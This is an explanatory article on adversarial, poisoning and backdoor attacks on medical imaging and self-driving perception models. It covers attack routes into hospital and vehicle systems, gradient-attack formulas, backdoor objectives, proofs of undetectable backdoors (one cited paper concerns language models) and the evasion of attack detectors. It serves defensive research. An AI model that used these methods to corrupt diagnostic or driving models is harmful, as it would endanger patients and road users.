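# Adversarial and backdoor attacks on medical imaging and autonomous driving perception

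## Medical and driving perception systems, and how they can be attacked

Adversarial and backdoor attacks are deliberate attempts to make a machine-learning model give wrong answers, either by altering its input or by tampering with its training data. They matter most where a wrong answer can injure someone. Hospitals use deep neural networks to read X-rays, CT scans and pathology slides, and carmakers use them to find vehicles, people and signs in sensor data. A deep neural network is a long chain of simple calculations whose parameters, often many millions of numbers, come from training on examples. No one writes the resulting rule by hand, and it can fail in ways its makers don't expect. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates a key discovery to 2013, when two research groups independently worked out how to compute small alterations to an input that change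 a model's answer.

### The path of a chest X-ray

The X-ray machine saves its image as a file in DICOM, the standard format for medical scans, and sends it to the hospital's PACS, or picture archiving and communication system. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes a PACS as a network around a central server that receives scans from the imaging devices, stores them, and retrieves them for radiologists to read. A copy also goes to the computer that runs the AI model, which may be outside the hospital. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a setup for CT scans in which the PACS sends each finished study to a cloud server that selects the applicable algorithms. The results come back as overlays for the radiologist to check and as entries in the written report.

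*Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* lists several kinds of model output: probabilities, masks that outline a region, signals that move a patient up the queue, and coordinates of a suspected abnormality. Some models now also write text. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied one in live use in a 12-hospital system. It drafted a report in a median of 3 seconds. The radiologist then verified and edited the draft, spending about 160 seconds on documentation, compared with about 189 seconds without a draft.

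An attacker could intervene at several points along this path, the earliest before any file exists. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) maps the weak points of digital pathology and includes tampering with the glass slides. A scan altered on its way into the PACS, or in storage, reaches both the model and the radiologist, but if the attacker alters only the copy sent to the AI server, the radiologist still has the original. Anyone who can influence the model's training images, their labels or the finished parameters can also attack the model itself. An intruder could also rewrite the result on its way back, which requires no machine learning and belongs to ordinary computer security.

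Most of these routes require access to hospital systems, which is plausible for an attacker to gain. According to *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), more than 90% of healthcare institutions use a PACS, and many of these systems lack modern security features. *Clinical AI in Radiology* lists imaging networks as frequent targets of ransomware. Ransomware gangs lock or steal files, though, which is a different and less specialised crime than altering a scan so that a model misreads it.

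### The path of a video frame

A camera frame is processed faster than a medical scan, and fewer people are involved. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on vehicles and divides the vehicle's software into perception, planning and control. The detector takes the frame and returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, such as "pedestrian, 0.93". Tracking software links the boxes from one frame to the next to estimate the pedestrian's speed and direction. The planner adds the vehicle's own position, predicts where other road users will go and chooses a path. Electronic control units then steer, accelerate or brake. Each module treats the previous module's output as correct, so a missed pedestrian can lead to a collision and a falsely detected one to a sudden stop.

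An attacker can interfere with a driving system without breaking into it, since a sticker on a sign, an odd object on a car roof or a projected image changes what any passing camera records. Attackers can also corrupt sensor readings with lasers, radio signals, electromagnetic interference and even sound. Within the software, they can target the step that combines data from several sensors, and they can tamper with the training data long before the car is on the road. Khan and colleagues distinguish hiding attacks, which make a real object go undetected, from appearing attacks, which make the system detect an object that is not there.

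### How the two sectors differ

The sectors differ most in what happens between the model's output and its consequence. A medical image usually travels through files and networks, and a doctor may look at it before anyone treats the patient. A vehicle must act on an open scene within a fraction of a second. *Deep Multi-modal Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Haase-Schütz and colleagues, 2019) cites two laser-based detectors that need 225 and 25 milliseconds to process their input. At 50 km/h, a car travels about three metres in 225 milliseconds and 35 centimetres in 25.

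A doctor's review gives some protection. In the hospital study by Huang and colleagues, radiologists made roughly three word changes for every ten words in a typical chest draft, so they were not simply approving the drafts. But we can infer little from this about whether they would catch a planted error, and review cannot help much if an attacker has altered the scan so convincingly that the doctor sees the false tumour too. The model's output can also arrive before the doctor's review. The same team tested automatic flags for collapsed lungs, which were ready a median of 24 seconds after the examination, while radiologists called the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. The hospital ran the flags silently, but one that used them to order its queue would be relying on the model alone during that interval.

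Repeated observation partly protects a car from attacks. The car records the same stop sign in dozens of frames, from changing distances and angles, so an attack that works in one frame may not change how the car drives. System-level success, meaning an attack that changes what the whole product does, is much harder to show than one wrong label on one frame.

### Networks, sensors and fusion

The convolutional network is an older, widely used design for image analysis. It slides small filters across the image, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine these responses into larger shapes. For segmentation, which labels every pixel, engineers pair an encoder that compresses the image into a coarse summary with a decoder that expands the summary back to full size. U-Net, the usual design in medicine, adds direct links from encoder to decoder to preserve fine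 detail, such as the exact outline of a tumour, that compression would otherwise lose.

A transformer instead cuts the image into patches and calculates, for every pair, how strongly one patch should influence the other, so distant parts of the image can interact from the first layer. A vision-language model joins an image network to a text network and produces text or, in some vehicles, actions. The report-drafting model that Huang and colleagues tested is small, with an 86-million-parameter transformer that encodes the X-ray and a 125-million-parameter text model that writes the report.

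Feng and colleagues explain that vehicles rely on three main sensors with different weaknesses. Cameras record fine texture but work poorly in bad light and don't measure depth directly. LiDAR times the reflections of laser pulses to produce a cloud of 3D points. These points give accurate distances but little texture, and they are sparse on faraway objects. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and it works in fog and darkness, but its resolution is too low to tell many objects apart.

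Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed data before the network extracts features, so the network can use everything the sensors recorded, but it is sensitive to any misalignment between them. Late fusion gives each sensor its own network and merges the outputs, for instance by accepting a LiDAR box when it overlaps a camera box by enough. This makes it easy to add or replace a sensor but discards intermediate detail. Mid-level fusion joins the networks at an intermediate stage. Feng and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that any of the three is better than the others.

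Combining several sensors makes a driving perception system much harder to attack in some cases, but not all. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five camera-radar systems and found that altering the camera images substantially worsened both object detection and depth estimation.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers usually limit the change with a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 allows a change of eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, which most people would not notice. Wang and colleagues added one fixed, faint noise pattern to images of colorectal tissue and cut the accuracy of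 a classifier built on the pathology model UNI2-h from about 97% to 12%. The familiar driving example is a stop sign that a classifier mislabels as a speed-limit sign. NIST describes one attack on sign recognition that used only black and white stickers. Stickers exceed any small pixel budget because they change a small area a great deal, and anyone can see them, but the attack works because passers-by assume they are vandalism or don't care.

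Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, warn against assuming that results from everyday photographs apply to medical scans. The decisive region of a medical image often covers only a few pixels, so a filter meant to remove an attacker's noise may also remove the lesion. Anatomy also looks similar across patients, which attackers can exploit.

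Poisoning corrupts the training data, or the training itself, so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. The simplest form of poisoning is label flipping, which changes the labels but not the images. For example, if an attacker deletes the "cyclist" label from some street scenes in a training set, the resulting detector may miss cyclists everywhere, with no further action from the attacker. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes an insider with PACS access who causes a pneumonia detector to miss cases in one demographic group, and estimates that discovery would take 6 to 12 months. The scenario is hypothetical, but the risk is real because average performance across all patients can look good while the model does badly on one group.

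A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger may be a small patch, a faint pattern, a natural object or a slight warping of the image. In the classic 2017 method, which NIST describes, the attacker adds a patch to some training images and relabels them with the class the attacker wants, so the model learns to associate the patch with that class. The attacker must act during training and again later to present the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so it passes ordinary accuracy tests. Khan and colleagues cite a driving example in which traffic cones serve as the trigger and disrupt lane detection. *BAPLe++* (2026) examines backdoors hidden in learned prompts, the small add-ons that adapt a large general medical model to a task such as reading chest X-rays. A hospital could download a sound model and still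 acquire a backdoor through the prompt. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists tampered parameters and compromised pre-trained models as other ways to introduce a backdoor.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's parameters and gradients, which measure how the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Few real attackers would have this access, but researchers assume it to test how a system holds up in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the parameters. An adaptive attack takes account of the defence it faces,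 which a white-box attacker may know in full.

A transfer attack does not require access to the target model's internals. The attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and uses them on the target, which often has similar weaknesses. The noise pattern that Wang and colleagues computed on UNI2-h also reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on a different model, Virchow2, to 25.5%, although they had not used Virchow2's internals.

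### Measuring damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model gets right. It depends on where the user sets the cut-off between "sick" and "healthy", so medical papers often prefer the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. A strong attack can push it below 0.5, which means the model tends to give healthy patients higher scores than sick ones.

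For segmentation, the Dice score is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. If a tumour covers 100 pixels and the model marks 80, of which 60 are correct, the score is 120/180, or 0.67. Object detection is usually scored with average precision, which penalises both false alarms and missed objects. It measures the fraction of reported boxes that are correct, averaged as the detector finds more of the real objects. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true one by a set minimum. Mean average precision averages the result over object classes. Because it is calculated over a whole dataset, it can stay high even when the detector misses a pedestrian in the car's path.

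Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's result. It causes the most trouble of any measure, though it looks the simplest. In a hypothetical experiment, a model reads 800 of 1,000 chest X-rays correctly before an attack. The attack makes it misread 400 of those 800, and it still misreads the 200 it got wrong before.

| What counts as a success | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
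| Any wrong answer after the attack, out of all images | 600 of 1,000 | 60% |
| An answer that went from right to wrong, out of all images | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
| An answer that went from right to wrong, out of those right at the start | 400 of 800 | 50% |

If every wrong answer counted as a success, an attacker who did nothing would have a 20% success rate, because the model already gets 20% of the readings wrong. This rule also makes an attack look more effective on a less accurate model. If the model had started with only 300 correct readings out of 1,000 and the attack had made 30 of them wrong, the rule would report a 73% success rate, although the attack had changed only one correct answer in ten.

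Papers calculate attack success rates differently. *SoundBreak* (2026), on models that take sound and video, and *SAIPAS* (2025), on radar images, both count only inputs that the model originally got right, while *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all samples. Dong and colleagues' formal definition of an adversarial example requires only that the altered image be misclassified and close to the original, so an image the model already misread would qualify with no alteration. *SoK* (2024), a different paper from the vehicle review with the same short title, makes the sensible proposal to run the same test on unaltered inputs and report how much worse the model does under attack. Papers would still differ in other ways. *Back in Black* (2021) points out that only some require an attack to succeed within a fixed number of queries, so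 success rates of 92% and 100% from two papers may not show which attack is stronger.

For backdoors, Abbasi and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Taken literally, this includes images that already belonged to that class, so careful experimenters exclude them.

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested 3,500 combinations of attack, model, perturbation budget and medical dataset, and counted every misclassified input as a success. For transfers between convolutional networks, average success stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as the budget rose sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. Curl and colleagues conclude that success has little to do with the size of the perturbation. But the steady rates could also reflect errors the models make without any attack. The team used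 models pretrained on everyday photographs and did not train them further on medical images. A model that guesses at random among the nine tissue types in one of the datasets is wrong 89% of the time. Baseline errors cannot explain everything, since attacks with full access to the model succeeded more often than transfers did. But without clean accuracy alongside these rates, readers cannot tell how many of the failures the attacks caused.

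## What mathematical analysis shows

### Attacks that follow the gradient

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters θ to lower the loss, L(θ, x, y), on a fixed set of images. The loss is low when the model gives the correct label y a high probability for the input x. A white-box attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise the loss.

For a small change δ, the loss rises by approximately

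g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where gᵢ is the gradient for input i, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel value changes. If no δᵢ may be larger than ε in either direction, each term is greatest when δᵢ is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. Making that choice for every pixel value gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

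x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the list of all the gᵢ, "sign" replaces each of them with +1 or −1, and x′ is the adversarial example. The attack needs only one gradient calculation, of the kind that every training step uses. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image, which may be a poor guide by the time the image has moved a full ε. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of robustness:

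xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The image after t steps is xₜ, and α is the step size. The projection Π resets any pixel value that has moved more than ε from where it began. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 can reach 0.53 in three steps, and the projection cancels a fourth step upwards. (The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

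PGD can get stuck at a change that raises the model's loss more than any nearby change but isn't the worst possible. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is good evidence for the small images they used, but not proof. A successful PGD attack proves that a model is vulnerable, but a better search might still succeed where PGD fails.

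### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why these attacks are powerful using a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the model has n inputs and the average absolute weight is m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. With m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the log-odds of disease, this is enough to raise the model's estimated probability from 5% to 95%.

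Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. Suppose all the weights have the same size and each pixel value moves up or down by 1/255 at random. Each input then adds or subtracts εm, and most of these contributions cancel. Their variances add up to n(εm)², so the typical shift is εm√n, or about 0.015, which would raise the estimate of 5% to roughly 5.1%. The attacker's shift, εmn, is larger by a factor of √n, here about 388. This factor is somewhat smaller when the weights differ in size, because a few large weights then dominate both totals.

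Mathematical analysis explains why a model can cope with a grainy X-ray but fail under a fainter, deliberate change, and why training on random noise gives poor protection against such changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise added, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) still caused errors on 86% to 90% of test images. Training on FGSM examples cut the figure to about 18%.

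This calculation overstates the attacker's power in some medical cases. Software often copies a greyscale X-ray into three identical colour channels, so an attacker who alters the original file must make the same change in all three. If the three weights for each pixel are equal in size but random in sign, the largest possible shift falls by half, to about 3. The growth with n also depends on m staying the same, but a model for larger images could rely on more pixels, each with a smaller weight.

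Deep networks depart from the linear explanation in more basic ways. Many are piecewise linear, with different weights applying in different regions of the input space. The linear explanation assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie in different regions, with significantly more region boundaries along the FGSM direction than along a random one. Mądry and colleagues also found that the most damaging changes match the original gradient less and less as ε grows. In a linear model, FGSM would be optimal, so PGD could not improve on it.

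The linear argument shows that small changes can add up to a large effect, but not that every network must be vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can in principle represent a function that resists such changes, though training may not find it.

### Why clean tests miss a backdoor

A backdoor attacker wants low loss on two jobs at once. Let f(x; θ) be the model's output, T(x) the image with the trigger added, t the attacker's target label and ℓ the loss on one image. The attacker wants parameters θ that minimise

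average of ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + λ × average of ℓ(f(T(x); θ), t)

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images, the second is the loss on triggered images, and λ is the weight of the second relative to the first. An attacker who controls the training code can choose λ directly. An attacker who can only poison the data controls λ through the poisoning rate ρ, because ordinary training averages the loss over all images, and a fraction ρ of them are triggered. This makes λ equal to ρ/(1 − ρ), or about 0.01 at a poisoning rate of 1%.

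Such a small weight usually doesn't matter, because the two jobs concern different inputs and so rarely conflict. For example, an attacker could add one unit to a working tumour classifier. The unit outputs zero unless a certain pattern fills the corner of the image, in which case it adds a large amount to the score for "no tumour". On every image without the pattern, the old and new models give the same answer. Training produces a less tidy result, but *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in large networks, which can memorise poisoned samples without getting much worse at benign ones.

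If the trigger never appears in clean data, a clean test set contains no information about the backdoor, however large the set is. Even if the trigger occurred naturally in one image per million, a test on 10,000 images would have only a 1% chance of including it, and the resulting error would look like an ordinary mistake. A common trigger lowers clean accuracy. If traffic cones set off the backdoor and the test data contain many cones, the model cannot both classify those images correctly and produce the attacker's output.

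### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a buyer can't detect some backdoors in a model even by examining its weights as well as its accuracy. In their setting, the attacker is the company that trains the classifier. It keeps a secret key that lets it change any input slightly to get a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

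Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor in any kind of classifier without it being detected by a buyer who can only submit inputs and read outputs. The attacker adds a routine that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its digital signature, and overrides the classifier whenever the signature is valid. Only the keyholder can produce valid signatures, so the buyer will never find one by chance. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on the same assumption. However, a buyer who can read the network might notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

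"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a backdoor can be hidden from a buyer who sees every weight and all the training data, but only for two narrow families of model, each with a single hidden layer. One family uses random Fourier features. The developer draws a layer of random weights, passes the weighted sums through a cosine and trains only the final layer. A malicious developer draws the random weights from a subtly different distribution, so that each weight vector multiplied by a secret pattern, the key, gives almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Adding the key to an image therefore shifts every cosine by about half a cycle and reverses its sign, which reverses the classifier's answer. The rest of the training follows the normal procedure, so a buyer who checked every step of the computation, but not the source of the random numbers, would find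 nothing wrong.

Detecting the altered weights would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The second family uses ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. Its proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the task of detecting that random data varies slightly more along a hidden direction that involves few coordinates. That assumption rests on the planted clique conjecture, which concerns finding a small group of fully interconnected nodes hidden in a large random network.

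No one has proved these assumptions, but they have held up so far. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026), decades of work have produced no efficient algorithm for finding groups much smaller than the square root of the network's size. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on structured lattices, which some encryption standards use, but found no improvement against unstructured ones, the kind that matters here. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, concludes that Anthropic's other results strengthen the foundations of cryptography based on unstructured lattices.

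In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the Fourier backdoor with two standard Python libraries. Using statistical tests, they found no detectable difference from clean models in weights or behaviour. However, they drew the weights with an approximate method by default, and passing a handful of tests is much weaker than the theorem's guarantee.

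A more serious objection is that this backdoor may not be useful, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point this out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* and offer a different construction for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. It requires whole-number inputs and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. An inspector with unlimited computing power would still have little chance of telling the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, because honestly trained models contain the same weakness and only the malicious trainer knows where it is. However, the key only lets the trainer find two different inputs that produce almost the same output, whereas the usual backdoor sends any triggered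 image to a chosen label.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to analysing the models that hospitals and carmakers use. The attack hides a faint signal in the final layers of a pretrained convolutional network or vision transformer and covers it with random noise. On a standard set of small photographs, the trigger produced the target label in 93.5% to 99.6% of cases, while accuracy on images without the trigger fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. If sparse PCA is computationally hard, as the paper assumes, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean model with the same kind of noise added.

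That comparison is the weak point, because ordinary training doesn't add such noise afterwards, and a buyer might be able to reject every model that shows signs of it. Choudhary and colleagues reply that a sound detector must accept the noisy clean model, because it gives the same answers as the original. This is true of a detector that must never raise a false alarm, but a hospital choosing a supplier can tolerate rejecting some harmless models.

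*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers any training method, provided the developer then scrambles the finished model with a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor may be removable even if it can't be detected. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that no one can see. For example, a program that adds numbers with wraparound, as on a clock, might be wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The user never enters x + y directly, so corrupting that answer doesn't help an attacker. All three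 answers are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many repetitions is almost always correct.

The same trick provably works on a machine-learning model, even an untrusted one, when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. But whether an X-ray shows pneumonia is unlikely to be such a simple function of its pixels, and no similar method exists for choosing random scans whose diagnoses add up to that of the original scan. Randomized smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the input, needs less structure in the labels, but an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers on all images close to the input.

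### What a second sensor adds

In a vehicle, redundancy might limit the damage from a compromised model or a fooled sensor, but the benefit depends on how the system combines the sensors' outputs. In a late-fusion system that reports an object when either the camera or the LiDAR detects it, an attacker must fool both to hide a pedestrian but only one to create a false obstacle. If the system requires both sensors to agree, the attacker can hide the pedestrian by fooling one but must fool both to create a false obstacle.

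Suppose that an attack on any one sensor works 20% of the time, independently of the others:

| Rule for reporting an object | Chance of hiding a real one | Chance of creating a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors detects it | 4% | 36% |
| Both sensors detect it | 36% | 4% |
| At least two of three sensors detect it | 10% | 10% |

With two sensors, the designer has to trade off missed pedestrians against needless braking. Adding a third sensor and taking a majority vote lowers both risks to about 10%, half the 20% of a single sensor, but requires more hardware. These figures assume that the sensors fail independently. If any object that fooled one sensor also fooled the others, every entry in the table would be 20%, and the extra sensors would not reduce either risk.

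Jointly trained fusion follows neither rule. The network combines numerical features from the sensors, and nothing limits how strongly one sensor can count against another. For example, a detector might add a camera contribution to a LiDAR contribution and report a pedestrian when the total is above zero. Normally the camera contributes +3 and the LiDAR +2. If the camera fails and contributes nothing, the total is still +2 and the car detects the pedestrian. But an attacker who pushes the camera's contribution to −4 brings the total to −2, and the detector misses the pedestrian although the LiDAR data are intact. Under the "either" rule, the camera can fail to report the pedestrian but can't cancel the LiDAR's detection.

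Training does little to prevent a network from relying heavily on one sensor. The sensors mostly agree in ordinary driving data, so this reliance adds almost no error until someone attacks that sensor. This is consistent with the tests on camera-radar systems in which altered camera images alone worsened detection.

### Assumptions and real systems

Mathematics can show what follows from assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold in real systems. FGSM and PGD assume that the attacker controls the exact numbers that reach the network. In a hospital, software may first resize the scan or adjust its contrast, and on the road, a camera captures the attacker's pattern through a lens in changing light. An analysis of one frame also ignores what a vehicle does between frames. For example, a production sign reader can keep a sign in memory after the car has passed it.

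The backdoor proofs assume a malicious trainer with considerable skill, and they give no estimate of how many such trainers exist. Their guarantees become exact only as models grow without limit, so they don't give the computing power needed to expose a backdoor in a network of a given size. The 20% success rate in the fusion example is invented. Measuring a real rate requires attacking real sensors, both separately and together, because the benefit of redundancy depends on how often the sensors fail at the same time.

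## Experiments that alter the medical image given to a trained model

In most experiments on medical evasion attacks, researchers train a model on a public collection of scans, alter images that the model has not seen, and count how many of its answers change. The experiments involve no patients, hospital networks or commercial products. They are easy to repeat, so researchers have published many of them, but the results depend heavily on what the researchers assume the attacker knows and at which stage they alter the image.

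### Early tests on eyes, chests and skin

Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built three classifiers modelled on well-known medical systems. One was for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and one for melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. All three started from ResNet-50, a convolutional network that had been pretrained, or trained beforehand, on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

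The team tried two attacks. One used PGD to add faint noise with a budget of 0.02, which is about five brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The other pasted on a visible patch, computed in advance to work on any image and at any angle. In the black-box versions, the team computed the attack on a separately trained model with the same architecture, then used it on the target. As a control, they pasted on patches made from ordinary images that the model had assigned most confidently to the wrong class.

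| Accuracy | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint noise, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint noise, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Under white-box noise, the models gave their wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%, so a rule that sends uncertain cases to a doctor would not have caught them. The control suggests that the adversarial patches did far more than cover part of the image. For chest X-rays, though, the control's accuracy is misleading. It stayed at 92.1% while the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.94 to 0.54, which is close to guessing. This can happen when most patients in the test set are healthy, because a model can then reach high accuracy by calling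 nearly everyone healthy.

Anyone looking at the image would notice the patch, so it is mainly a threat when no person reviews the image, for example if an insurer checked claims automatically. The faint noise is harder to notice, but an attacker must add it digitally to each image before the model receives it.

### Whether medical models are easier targets

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) ran white-box attacks on the same three tasks with much smaller changes. Changing each pixel by at most 1/255, PGD cut accuracy to 0% on retinal images and chest X-rays and to 0.4% on skin images. Since their pixel values ran from −1 to 1, this limit is half a brightness step. They conclude that medical models are much easier to attack than models for ImageNet photographs, where attacks often need more than 8/255.

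Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for why networks that read medical images are vulnerable to small changes. The first is that medical images are full of biological texture. Gradient maps of several examples showed the network responding to large areas that had little to do with the diagnosis. They consider this only a partial answer, because some everyday photographs have complex textures too. They put more weight on network size. ResNet-50 was designed for a much harder task than telling a diseased retina from a healthy one, and they argue that the spare capacity makes the loss rise very steeply around each image. Their plots do show steeper slopes around medical images than around everyday ones. But a steep loss is nearly the same thing as vulnerability to small changes, so the plots do not establish that network size is the cause. That would require training networks of different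 sizes on the same scans.

The comparison with everyday photographs is also uneven because the 8/255 figure comes from another study, in which the attacker had to make the model output one chosen label, whereas Ma and colleagues counted any error as a success. Their chest X-ray model was weak before any attack, with 94% accuracy but an area under the curve of only 0.61.

Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, made a fairer comparison by running the same attacks on four models with the same convolutional architecture, VGG16. They trained three to recognise cancer, in lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI respectively, and the fourth to classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The table gives each model's accuracy under PGD.

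| Budget (ε) | CT | Mammography | MRI | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% | 86.1% |
| 0.001 | 41.8% | 45.4% | 61.4% | 85.3% |
| 0.002 | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% | 81.9% |
| 0.004 | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% | 71.9% |

The medical models clearly failed sooner. At ε = 0.004, in the bottom row, the attack had reversed almost every answer on all three kinds of scan. The MRI model had two possible answers and got 6.4% of the clean images wrong, so reversing every answer would make only those 6.4% correct. The CT and mammography accuracies are also within about a percentage point of those models' clean error rates. The MRI figure is lowest because that model was the most accurate on clean images, not because MRI scans are the most vulnerable. At ε = 0.001, the MRI model held up best.

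Image size may explain part of the gap between medical and everyday images. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the combined effect of many tiny changes can grow with the number of pixels. If the scans entered the network at a higher resolution, the attacker could change more pixels, regardless of what the scans showed.

Joel and colleagues also found that the images the attack flipped most easily were often ones the model misclassified even without it. When they excluded the most easily flipped fifth of the test images, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.9 percentage points for CT, 3.7 for mammography and 5.2 for MRI. A hospital could use the attack to identify such images and send them to a radiologist instead.

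### Detecting an attack, and hiding from the detector

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Ma and colleagues trained simple detectors to tell clean images from altered ones by their features. The detector that used features from near the end of the network had an area under the curve above 0.98 for every attack and all three tasks. When trained on one attack, it also detected the other three perfectly. On everyday photographs, by contrast, established detectors often score below 0.80 against some of these attacks.

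Their explanation is that a successful attack on a medical image draws the network's attention away from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, whereas an attack on a photograph of a cat might only shift attention from the ear to the face. Clean medical images also have fairly simple features, so any distortion stands out.

Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, gave a mathematical reason and then used it to defeat the detectors. The last step of a two-class network multiplies each feature zᵢ by one weight for each class, wᵢ₀ and wᵢ₁. If the attacker wants class 1, the gradient of the loss for that feature is

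(1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

where p₁ is the probability that the network currently gives to class 1. The weights are fixed, and (1 − p₁) is the same for every feature. Each step of the attack therefore pushes the features in the same direction, until they lie far from those of any normal image.

To avoid this, Yao and colleagues recorded where the features of normal images cluster in each layer and added a penalty for leaving those clusters:

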